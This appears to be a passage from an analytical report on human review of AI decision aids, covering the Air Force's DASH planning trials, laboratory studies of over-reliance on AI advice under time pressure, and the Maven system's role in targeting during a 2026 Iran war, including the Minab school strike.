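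The software had the same briefing, but the developers of the winning tool had cleaned up its data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form their program could use. The 97 percent is therefore partly a result of careful human work done before timing began. It is also the best tool's score, while the 48 percent is for human performance in general. The Air Force hasn't released scores for the other tools or said how many plans it evaluated.

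A gap of 49 points is still too large to dismiss. The best software probably did write sounder plans than these crews on unfamiliar problems with a lot of data to remember. But the figures come from the Air Force, mostly through its public affairs staff, and nobody outside has checked them. The Air Force also runs the trials and wants the technology. According to Ohlund, none of the tools was ready for operational use. By contrast, US forces have already used the Maven Smart System in war.

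### Choosing from 6,000 plans

The vendors' tools produced 6,000 plans in an hour. At 30 seconds each, an officer would need 50 hours to read them all. With 20 problems in the hour, the officer has three minutes per problem, which is enough to read six of the roughly 300 plans for each, so the rest have to be filtered out some other way.

In DASH 2 the software did this itself, ranking its recommendations by the commander's intent (a statement of what the operation should achieve) and the changing situation. The ranking is a second filter, applied after the generator has already left out every option it failed to produce. Designers have not settled how to build this second filter. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), which describes similar software for ground combat, lists the best way to group results for a decision-maker as an open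 research question.

Suppose the ranking leaves five plans, and that each has the same chance of being valid regardless of the others. The chance that all five are valid is that probability raised to the fifth power. One DASH 2 vendor's tool had a validity rate of about 70 percent, which the Air Force thought a single fix would have raised above 90. Those two rates and the 97 percent from DASH 3 give the following results:

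| Chance that each plan is valid | All five valid | At least one valid |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| 97% | 86% | Over 99.9% |

On these assumptions, an officer almost always has a sound plan to choose, even with the weakest tool. But at 70 percent, the list usually includes at least one bad plan too, and the officer has to tell the sound plans from the bad ones.

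The assumption that plans fail independently is optimistic. If one fix would have raised a tool's success rate from 70 percent to more than 90, about two-thirds of its failures probably had the same cause. In the extreme case, where all five plans for a problem share any flaw, the officer would see five good plans 70 percent of the time and five bad ones the other 30 percent, and asking the same tool for more plans wouldn't help.

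Ranking could raise or lower the odds that the plans at the top of the list are sound. If the tool can detect its weaker plans, it will rank them lower. But a tool without weather data will score an infrared weapon as if the sky were clear, and the flawed plan may come out on top. The validity rate for all the plans a tool generates therefore doesn't measure how good the top five are.

Linking the tools together, as in MASH, adds another source of error. If each of three tools is right 97 percent of the time and a mistake by any of them spoils the plan, about 91 percent of plans are sound. If each tool is right 90 percent of the time, the share of sound plans falls to about 73 percent. Each tool also limits the options available to the next. If the first tool's output leaves out jamming an enemy radar, the later tools won't include it, and an officer looking at the finished plans may not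 notice that jamming was possible.

### What the officers added

The clearest human contribution to the plans was the goal. The briefing documents contained the commander's intent, which was written before the problems arrived, and the software ranked its recommendations according to that intent. In July 2026 the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the runs, which would show whether the crews and their software could keep up, but the Air Force has not said how they did.

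Officers also used the plans as drafts. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and valued it as a starting point. The time needed to repair such drafts complicates the comparison of speeds. If a plan takes under a minute to write and ten minutes to repair, the officer saves about eight of the 19 minutes that people usually needed, but the software's reported time includes only the first minute.

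The software sometimes added options that people would have missed. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop during DASH 2 that he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needed to investigate something, though a space asset might do the job without endangering a crew. He also said that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Operators may therefore be least able to check the unfamiliar options that most improve the list.

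People may also be poor at checking plans because they forget the briefing, which Ohlund said partly explained their weak scores in DASH 3. An officer who has forgotten a missile's range won't notice that a plan exceeds it. Software misses whatever nobody has entered, such as the weather. It might therefore make sense to have a program check each plan against the supplied data while officers look for what the data omits. The Air Force hasn't published a test of that arrangement.

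Decisions about risk may belong to a more distant commander. Ohlund points out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and instead prepares options for a general. He wants computers to prepare those options and give the right commander the "highest quality menu of decisions". The general would then sign off on a list that software had generated and ranked, perhaps with a battle manager's edits, and might know nothing about the hundreds of plans that were left out.

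The published results don't show how often officers caught a bad plan, and this matters more for judging their role than any of the speed figures. Let v be the share of plans that are valid and c the share of bad plans that officers catch. If officers consider plans in random order, accept every valid one and try another whenever they catch a flaw, the share of accepted plans that are valid is

**v ÷ (v + (1 − v) × (1 − c))**

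| Plans valid before review | Officers catch none | Officers catch half | Officers catch nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 82% | 96% |
| 97% | 97% | 98.5% | 99.7% |

Officers who catch nine bad plans in ten make the 70 percent tool almost as safe as the 97 percent tool is without review. If they catch none, their review doesn't make the chosen plan more likely to be valid, though they may still choose the plan that best fits the commander's aims. General Claude expects to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to make sure plans are viable. His expectation is reasonable given the errors he saw, but it assumes that c is high, which no published result supports.

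The catch rate also depends on how commanders use the time the software saves. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Air Force's model of decisions, told DefenseScoop that he wants people to have more time for moral decisions and creative solutions. If the captain's team in MASH uses the tool to complete six taskings an hour instead of one, it has ten minutes for each. Experiments on time limits give some idea of how such pressure affects review, but the reported results of the DASH trials don't cover this effect.

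The Air Force could measure the catch rate with little extra work. Its 711th Human Performance Wing already collects data on the operators' performance and workload, and may know more than the service has released. The organisers could insert plans with known flaws into the menus, then count how many of them the officers reject and how many sound plans they wrongly reject. They could also run the same problems twice, once with officers choosing and once with the software's top-ranked plan carried out automatically. If the outcomes were equally good, the officers' choice would add little besides formal authority.

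## Experiments on human review under time pressure

The Air Force has published how fast its officers chose plans in the DASH trials, but not how many flawed plans they caught. Laboratory experiments can measure how often people catch bad advice, because the researchers control when the advice is wrong and how long people have to notice. The experiments are less realistic, though, because most participants are online volunteers working on small tasks, and nobody gets hurt if they are careless.

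### Logic puzzles and pathology slides

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked volunteers to prescribe medicines to sick aliens (*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, 2024). Each puzzle showed an alien's symptoms and the rules linking that alien's symptoms to medicines, so everything needed for the answer was on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a passable one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. Two countdowns created time pressure, one for the session and one of 60 seconds for each puzzle. The puzzle countdown turned red at zero, but participants could continue.

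In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. The comparison was muddied because people who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after the timers disappeared. The second experiment therefore kept each of its 316 participants in one condition for 20 minutes:

| Form of help | Accuracy without / with timers | Seconds per puzzle without / with timers | Over-reliance without / with timers |
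|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | – |
| AI advice first | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

In the accuracy scores here, a passable medicine counts as half correct. Over-reliance is the share of puzzles with poor AI advice where the person still gave the AI's answer.

Without timers, the two forms of help hardly differed. With timers, people who saw the advice first copied poor recommendations much more often, but their accuracy stayed close to that of people who answered first, because copying was also the quickest way to get the easy points when the AI was right. At these speeds, someone who sees advice first finishes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, earning about 22 points and losing about 8 to mistakes. Someone who answers first finishes about 22 puzzles, earning about 17 points and losing about 5. Which approach is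 better depends on whether giving an alien the wrong prescription is worse than leaving one waiting.

Some participants copied poor advice far more than others, and how much they did so in the first ten minutes predicted how much they did so in the last ten. In an exploratory analysis of people who received a random mix of help under time pressure, the more reliant half scored 55 percent on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70 percent when they had to answer before seeing it. The less reliant half did about equally well either way and finished sooner with the advice first. Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify the over-reliant people in advance.

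Rosbach's team tested professionals and first published the results in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. Twenty-eight participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. At least two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system. The system was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, ten of the images had a 10-second countdown.

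The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or 7 percent, the AI was wrong and an expert who had been right without it gave a wrong estimate too. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the countdown and 19 without, but the countdown seemed to make the errors larger. The average distance from the true figure in these cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. Across all the images, the AI still reduced the average error under the countdown from 15.3 points to 12.2.

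The 7 percent figure understates how often wrong advice succeeded, because its denominator includes all the cases in which the AI was right. The AI's advice also corrected only 29 initially wrong assessments, so at the 25 percent threshold the experts lost more correct answers than they gained. However, everyone worked alone first and then with the AI, and no group repeated the task without help. Since experts' estimates vary from day to day, some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI. With 19 cases in each condition, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate effect of time pressure on how often reversals occurred.

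Rates measured only on wrong advice can be far higher. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The more experienced pathologists in Rosbach's study also relied less on the AI.

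### Faces, hotel reviews and council decisions

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system, and answered again. They were told, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time. Seeing its decision raised overall accuracy at every viewing time, and most at 2 seconds. When the system was wrong, seeing its decision lowered accuracy at every viewing time. On average, participants with its help did worse than the system alone.

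The photographs vanished before the system's decision appeared, so participants could not look again. Their position was closer to that of a border officer who has handed back the passport than that of a radiologist who still has the scan. The system also made only two errors at each speed. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, showed the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance.

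Pressure can also come from money. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 volunteers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task on which people do little better than chance. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. A correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus in every condition, but in one condition a wrong answer also cost 80 cents, and in another participants had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

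The deadline lowered accuracy. People spent about 20 seconds on each review, although they could have used the full 30 without penalty. When the AI's answer came with an explanation, hurried participants became worse at accepting advice that would have corrected them and at keeping a correct answer when the advice was bad. That looks more like a failure to tell good advice from bad than simple deference. The threat of losing money didn't make people more discerning. These results are tentative because pressure reliably predicted overall accuracy in the statistical models, but didn't reliably predict either measure of reliance.

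Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave people an open-ended decision. Their 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water pollution case. They had seven documents of uneven reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their choice. A chatbot running GPT-4o, which could answer questions about the documents, was available for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays scored points for valid arguments, references and comments on whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for errors and repetition:

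| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

People given 10 minutes did best when they had the chatbot from the start, but with 30 minutes the ranking reversed. The overall reversal is statistically reliable, but some of the differences between individual groups are not. With 10 minutes, for example, early access reliably beat late access but did not reliably beat having no chatbot. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so these ratings would not have revealed the differences in performance.

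### Less searching, anchoring and saved effort

A hurried reviewer might accept a wrong answer because they looked at less evidence, because the first answer they saw shifted their own answer towards it, or because they thought checking was not worth the time. The experiments support each explanation to a different degree.

Hua and colleagues describe earlier work with medical X-rays in which people examined the images less when they had an automated aid and less time. Zhi and colleagues recorded which documents their participants opened. People who started without the chatbot consulted many more documents while writing when they had 30 minutes instead of 10, but the extra time made little difference for people who had the chatbot from the start. Even with 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout could summarise only about two of the seven documents afterwards, compared with three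 for those who never had it. So an early answer can be enough to make people search less, even without a deadline.

Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on a later one. Swaroop and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence of it under time pressure, because the AI was equally reliable in both groups and only the order of the advice and the person's own answer differed. Under time pressure, over-reliance was 59 percent when the advice came first and 44 percent when the person answered first. Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by treating each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. For an expert who first estimated 20 percent when the AI estimated 40, the countdown would move the final estimate from about 28 percent to about 30. Both are above the 25 percent threshold, which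 may partly explain why time pressure made errors larger but not more frequent.

People anchor on human answers too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. A list stated which of the five answers were correct, so teachers needed only simple arithmetic to work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some and 2 for others. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark of 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system.

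When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, and those who thought it came from an AI, 1.6 points. The gap under the AI label was about 14 percent larger in these raw averages and 22 percent larger in the regression behind the published headline figure. When the mark was too generous, the label made no reliable difference. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, younger, more highly qualified and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark.

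The experiment did not vary the time available, so it can't show what effect a deadline would have. It also doesn't fully explain why the label mattered. Teachers who rated the AI as more capable tended to leave its harsh marks unchanged, but they gave those ratings after grading and may partly have been justifying what they had just done. The most important result may be that even when teachers thought a colleague had given the mark, they still ended up 1.4 points from the fair one, almost half the 3-point error that would have remained if they had accepted the mark unchanged.

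Relying on AI to save effort can be sensible when time is short. In *The PERFORM Study*, a time limit cut the accuracy of resident doctors working without AI from 73 to 50 percent on obstetrics and gynaecology cases, while the accuracy of language models fell from 77 to 68 percent. If a deadline lowers people's accuracy more than the software's, people should rely on the software more.

Rosbach's pathologists may have done roughly that. If the AI's errors were as large as an unhurried pathologist's and unrelated to them, the most accurate weighted average of the two estimates would give the AI a weight of 0.5. The countdown raised the pathologists' own average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points, which would raise the best weight for the AI to about 0.56. That increase is about as large as the one the researchers observed and interpreted as stronger anchoring, so we can't tell from these data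 whether the pathologists were biased or adjusting reasonably.

### Which cases to automate

If reviewers have too little time for every case, an organisation has to decide which cases they should see. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) works out how to make that decision from data. In its experiment, 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person assessed 30 statements, could search the web, and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each one was true. There was no deadline, so people chose how long to spend.

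The researchers began by calibrating the AI's estimates, so that about 70 percent of the statements it rated at 0.7 really were true. They then measured how often people were right at each value of the estimate. If the estimate is x, call that accuracy V(x). Someone who simply followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The rule is to let the software decide wherever

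**V(x) < the larger of x and 1 − x**

and to send the other cases to people. Three values from the first stage show how it works:

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | Accuracy of people shown the estimate | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | Software |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | A person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | Software |

People did better than the AI when its estimate lay between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse when it was more confident than that. From these measurements, the researchers predicted the accuracy of several ways of dividing the work:

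| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Software decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see the AI's estimate | 75.1% |
| Software decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the estimate | 74.8% |
| People decide everything and see the estimate | 73.5% |
| Software decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything without the estimate | 67.3% |

They then tested their predictions on new participants. Every arrangement they tried came within 1.6 percentage points of its predicted accuracy.

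When the AI was confident, people would have done better by following it, so they gave it too little weight overall. The researchers attribute this mainly to overconfidence. People responded about as much as they should have to the AI's estimate but put too much trust in what they had found or remembered themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true.

Yet the same people spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was evenly split. Suppose a web search catches 60 percent of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is 70 percent sure, searching raises the chance of a right answer by 18 percentage points, worth about 6 cents at the experiment's bonus of 35 cents per correct answer. If the AI is 95 percent sure, the gain is 3 points, or about 1 cent. It makes sense to check less carefully when the AI is more confident, but participants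 too often overruled it based on what they found in a brief check.

This is compatible with the puzzle and face experiments. Over-reliance is measured only on cases where the AI was wrong, so a person can copy many bad answers and still reject too many good ones. Hua's participants knew that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time but were still less accurate than it was. Telling them to be more sceptical would not have solved the problem, because they needed to be sceptical about different cases.

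When a reviewer has too little time, dividing the cases between the reviewer and the software could matter more than the small gains in accuracy suggest. The ambulance supervisor, for example, had a minute and a half for each of 240 assignments. If the software could safely settle 180 of them, the supervisor would have six minutes for each of the other 60, which is more than a proper check requires. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether people would use the extra time for proper checks.

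Their rule also depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated in the conditions where people use it. The Patriot misclassified the Tornado, and its display gave no reason to doubt the classification. A rule that automates confident cases would have accepted it without human review. An organisation that follows the rule would need people to check a random sample of the automated cases, or it would never find out that the calibration had got worse. The rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is reasonable for trivia about Wikipedia topics but not for identifying military targets or diagnosing tumours.

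Better models also change how the work should be divided between people and software. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send a substantial but much smaller share of statements to people. That arrangement would be barely more accurate than letting the software decide everything, so at least on this task, accuracy is no longer much of a reason to keep a person involved.

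### First judgments, delays and attention signals

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they can accept an answer. In the most common version, people give a first judgment before they see the advice. In Swaroop's timed experiment, this cut over-reliance by 15 percentage points, but people took a third longer on each puzzle and their accuracy didn't reliably improve. It also doesn't fully protect people from the AI's mistakes. Hua's and Haduong's participants gave a first answer and still went wrong when the AI did.

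The effect of a deadline also depends on which part of the process it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving people less time before their first answer had no consistent effect on how much they relied on the AI, while giving them less time to reconsider afterwards usually made them rely on it less. Hurried people who have already committed to an answer may keep it, which prevents some bad changes but also leads them to reject good advice.

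Delaying the AI's advice can also fail under time pressure. Haduong and Smith cite earlier work in which a pause before the AI's answer reduced anchoring. In the council experiment, participants who had 30 minutes and got the chatbot late wrote as many valid arguments as those without a chatbot, and their essays were less one-sided. Eight people who had argued only against the settlement added points in its favour after consulting the chatbot. With 10 minutes, late access produced the lowest average score of any group, and many participants said they had no time to use the chatbot properly. A delay that helps in a planning meeting could therefore do harm in a control room, where there is less time to decide.

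Asking for a first judgment burdens every reviewer but mostly helps some of them, so asking selectively would reduce the burden. Swaroop's results suggest asking only people who have recently copied bad advice, and only on hard cases. The experiment did not test this selective approach. An employer would also have to plant known errors in the work to identify over-reliant reviewers.

Training looks less promising on its own. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians completed a 20-hour course on AI and then worked through six fictitious cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Those who received advice with planted errors did significantly worse than those who received sound advice. The course didn't make physicians immune to bad advice, but it may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Goulas's team registered *How Context Shapes Teachers'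 Use of AI Grading* (2025), a trial of whether explanations and contextual cues help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

Another approach is to tell people when to concentrate without telling them what to do. In an article republished by the Wharton School, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 chess players, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games an AI system revealed the best move at critical moments. In others it only flagged those moments, and in the rest it gave no help.

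Naming the move helped players most on the critical move, but afterwards they made more mistakes and took longer to decide, apparently because they had not worked out the position for themselves. The bare alert improved the critical move less, but it also improved the moves that followed. Expert players got more than 70 percent of the benefit of a named move from the alert alone, while weaker players benefited less from it and often needed to be told the move.

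The fact-checking results support the same conclusion. When the software handled the cases the AI was confident about and people received only the uncertain ones, they did almost as well without the AI's estimate for each statement as with it. The estimate added little once people knew that a case needed their attention.

Alerts require time to think, and Poulidis and colleagues say that recommending a specific action may be better when speed is critical and the system is reliable, as when a pilot has to avoid a collision. Their chess advice was extremely accurate, so the experiment shows the harm of depending on a machine that is right, but not whether an alert would help a hurried person notice the machine's errors.

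## Target approval in the Iran war

The DASH trials tested planning software in simulated battles. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American officers were already using similar software, the Maven Smart System, to choose real targets. Maven, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines intelligence from many sources on one map. A user can select a target, compare ways of striking it, order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

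The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones and satellites were collecting far more images than people could look at. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day's images from one commercial satellite company. Maven's software goes through the images first and marks what people should look at.

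A target may first be detected by computer-vision programs, which scan live satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. People then confirm or correct the label. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The software has probably improved a great deal since then, but those figures explain why people check its labels.

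The next step is nomination, when someone proposes an object for attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officers can have Maven list targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Some nominations start with a detection, and others come from lists of fixed sites that analysts spend years compiling. Either way, US doctrine makes commanders responsible for establishing that the object is military, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target.

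Once an officer selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The officer compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, and picks one. The officer is choosing how to attack a target that someone has supposedly already identified.

Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone issues a strike order, so Maven works by consent. Public sources don't describe what the approver sees on the screen or how long an approval usually takes. After the strike, users watch its effects through surveillance feeds. Klare says the system can turn damage reports into new target lists within minutes.

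Since late 2024 Maven has also included Anthropic's language model Claude, which summarises documents and helps analysts develop plans. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work in a dispute over how the Pentagon may use Claude.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gives a similar count of "six, eight, ten". Putting everything in one program saves time and prevents copying mistakes. But everyone who handles a target may then work from the same record, so a wrong entry would look equally convincing at every step.

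### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer. CSIS says the first-day figure was ten times what was possible before Maven.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds for the campaign as a whole. This rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many teams worked in parallel and planners had chosen many of the targets long before the war. If 50 reviewers had each spent ten hours on the first day's list beforehand, each target would have received half an hour of review. Ten reviewers would have had six minutes per target. The Pentagon hasn't published the number of reviewers, so outsiders can't calculate how much time was available for review.

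An Army exercise better shows how much human time the software saved. In 2023 and 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people and is widely considered the most efficient in US history.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. The best support for this is how much time people used to spend gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that it once took 97 percent of their time and left only 3 percent for analysis. But 3 percent of 2,000 people's time equals 60 full-time analysts. Even if the software did all the gathering, 20 people would have only a third of the old analysis time for the same work. Cukor was speaking loosely, and not about that cell, but a hundredfold cut in staff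 seems too large to come from data collection alone, so either the software now does much of the analysis or people do less of it.

As with the DASH plans, higher volume means more mistakes at the same error rate. An armed force that strikes ten times as many targets a day has to cut its error rate to a tenth to keep the daily number of mistakes from rising.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and a pharmacy next to it. The school had just told parents to collect their children, and many parents said they had half an hour or less before the first explosion.

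Airwars (2026), a British organisation that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. The county prosecutor's final count was 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Earlier counts were higher. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026), a CNN article in Egypt Independent. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175 had died, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The Airwars figure is the most reliable because its researchers matched names against independent sources.

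The missiles seem to have hit the locations they were aimed at. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation, found that the school and at least six buildings in the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound were the only places struck within five kilometres over three days. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of the compound, and officers at Central Command, the headquarters for US forces in the Middle East, had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

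At least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, but the digital tool the analyst used had no link to the official target database. Other people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Outdated data was a known problem. In the mid-2010s, some of the military's target data for Syria was already 10 or 20 years old.

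Three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings, shortly before the war, to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources believed that this contributed directly to the Minab school strike.

Staff cuts may also have contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review listed reduced civilian-harm staffing among the causes, alongside old intelligence and reliance on Maven. The article therefore puts less of the blame on AI than its headline does. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI was also understaffed, with three of its ten posts filled by February 2026, the month of the strike, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio,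 2026). Nobody has reported a direct link between those vacancies and the Minab strike.

The government has not published an official explanation. Investigators from outside Central Command gave the command their findings in April. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry had "correlated" the attack with a US strike, which stops short of an admission. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. That month, a defence official told CNN that the investigation was continuing. Another official said the delay was because the failures went back years and involved many possible missteps. The Pentagon had still released nothing by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

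In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The investigators had written to Washington three times and received no reply.

### Human error or reliance on AI

Because the findings remain secret, the argument over AI's part in the strike relies mostly on unnamed officials. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blames human error. Its sources, who included former military officials, said the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which planners choose in advance from a list that Central Command has compiled over decades. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. At Minab, human analysts either missed a school visible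 in public sources or failed to enter it in the database.

Albergotti adds that AI could have prevented the strike. Software can compare old and new satellite images in detail, and even an internet search would have found the school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir denies responsibility and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told journalists in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

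Bloomberg published the main evidence on the other side in September. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises its investigation. Officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry described a chain of failures that included old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

Bloomberg's account is the better guide to what the inquiry concluded, because Albergotti was writing less than three weeks after the strike and his sources were largely describing how the military normally handles such a target. But "heavy reliance" could mean that the software put the building on the list, that it moved an existing entry up the ranking, or that officers assumed someone had already verified whatever appeared on the screen. Klare reports a preliminary assessment that the school had ended up on an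 AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but still calls AI's role unclear.

The wrong label was a human failure, and no public evidence suggests that the software produced it. AI may still have made the mistake more likely to kill people. If CSIS is right that US forces could previously have struck only a tenth as many targets, they would have had to leave about 900 of the first day's targets for later, perhaps including the school. But planners might have put a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz high even on a much shorter list.

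This may be difficult to settle, even with access to military records. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a US military spokesperson saying the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. If that is true, the military can't compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI.

### Which check could have caught the error

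People had at least four chances to discover the school before the strike and one chance to learn from it afterwards:

| Check | What could have revealed the school | What public accounts establish |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of the target database | The analyst's note, newer satellite images | An analyst noticed in 2019, but the database didn't change |
| Optional vetting | A fresh look at the intelligence, the school's website | Central Command reviewed its targets, but may not have ordered vetting |
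| Review in the last 24 to 48 hours | A comparison of old and new images | Unclear whether anyone requested one |
| Approval of the strike | A warning on the approver's screen | No description of what the approver saw |
| Damage assessment | Footage and reports from Minab | Staff reportedly knew within hours that they had hit a school |

The database was the best place to catch the error, because one correction there would have protected the school in every later review. The error was also plain from satellite images, which showed a playground, sports markings, and walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the base. All of these had appeared years before the attack.

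Vetting was the next best chance. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for strikes on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting was a neglected career and that he could hardly find people for it as early as 2017. Because vetting is optional, it is an obvious step to drop when a command has too few people to do it.

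By the final review, the error had become harder to see. Reviewers who noticed something odd could ask for software to compare images of the site in detail, which could have exposed the mistake. But Albergotti points out that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. An automatic comparison for every target would not have depended on their suspicion. Some targeting experts have since suggested checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

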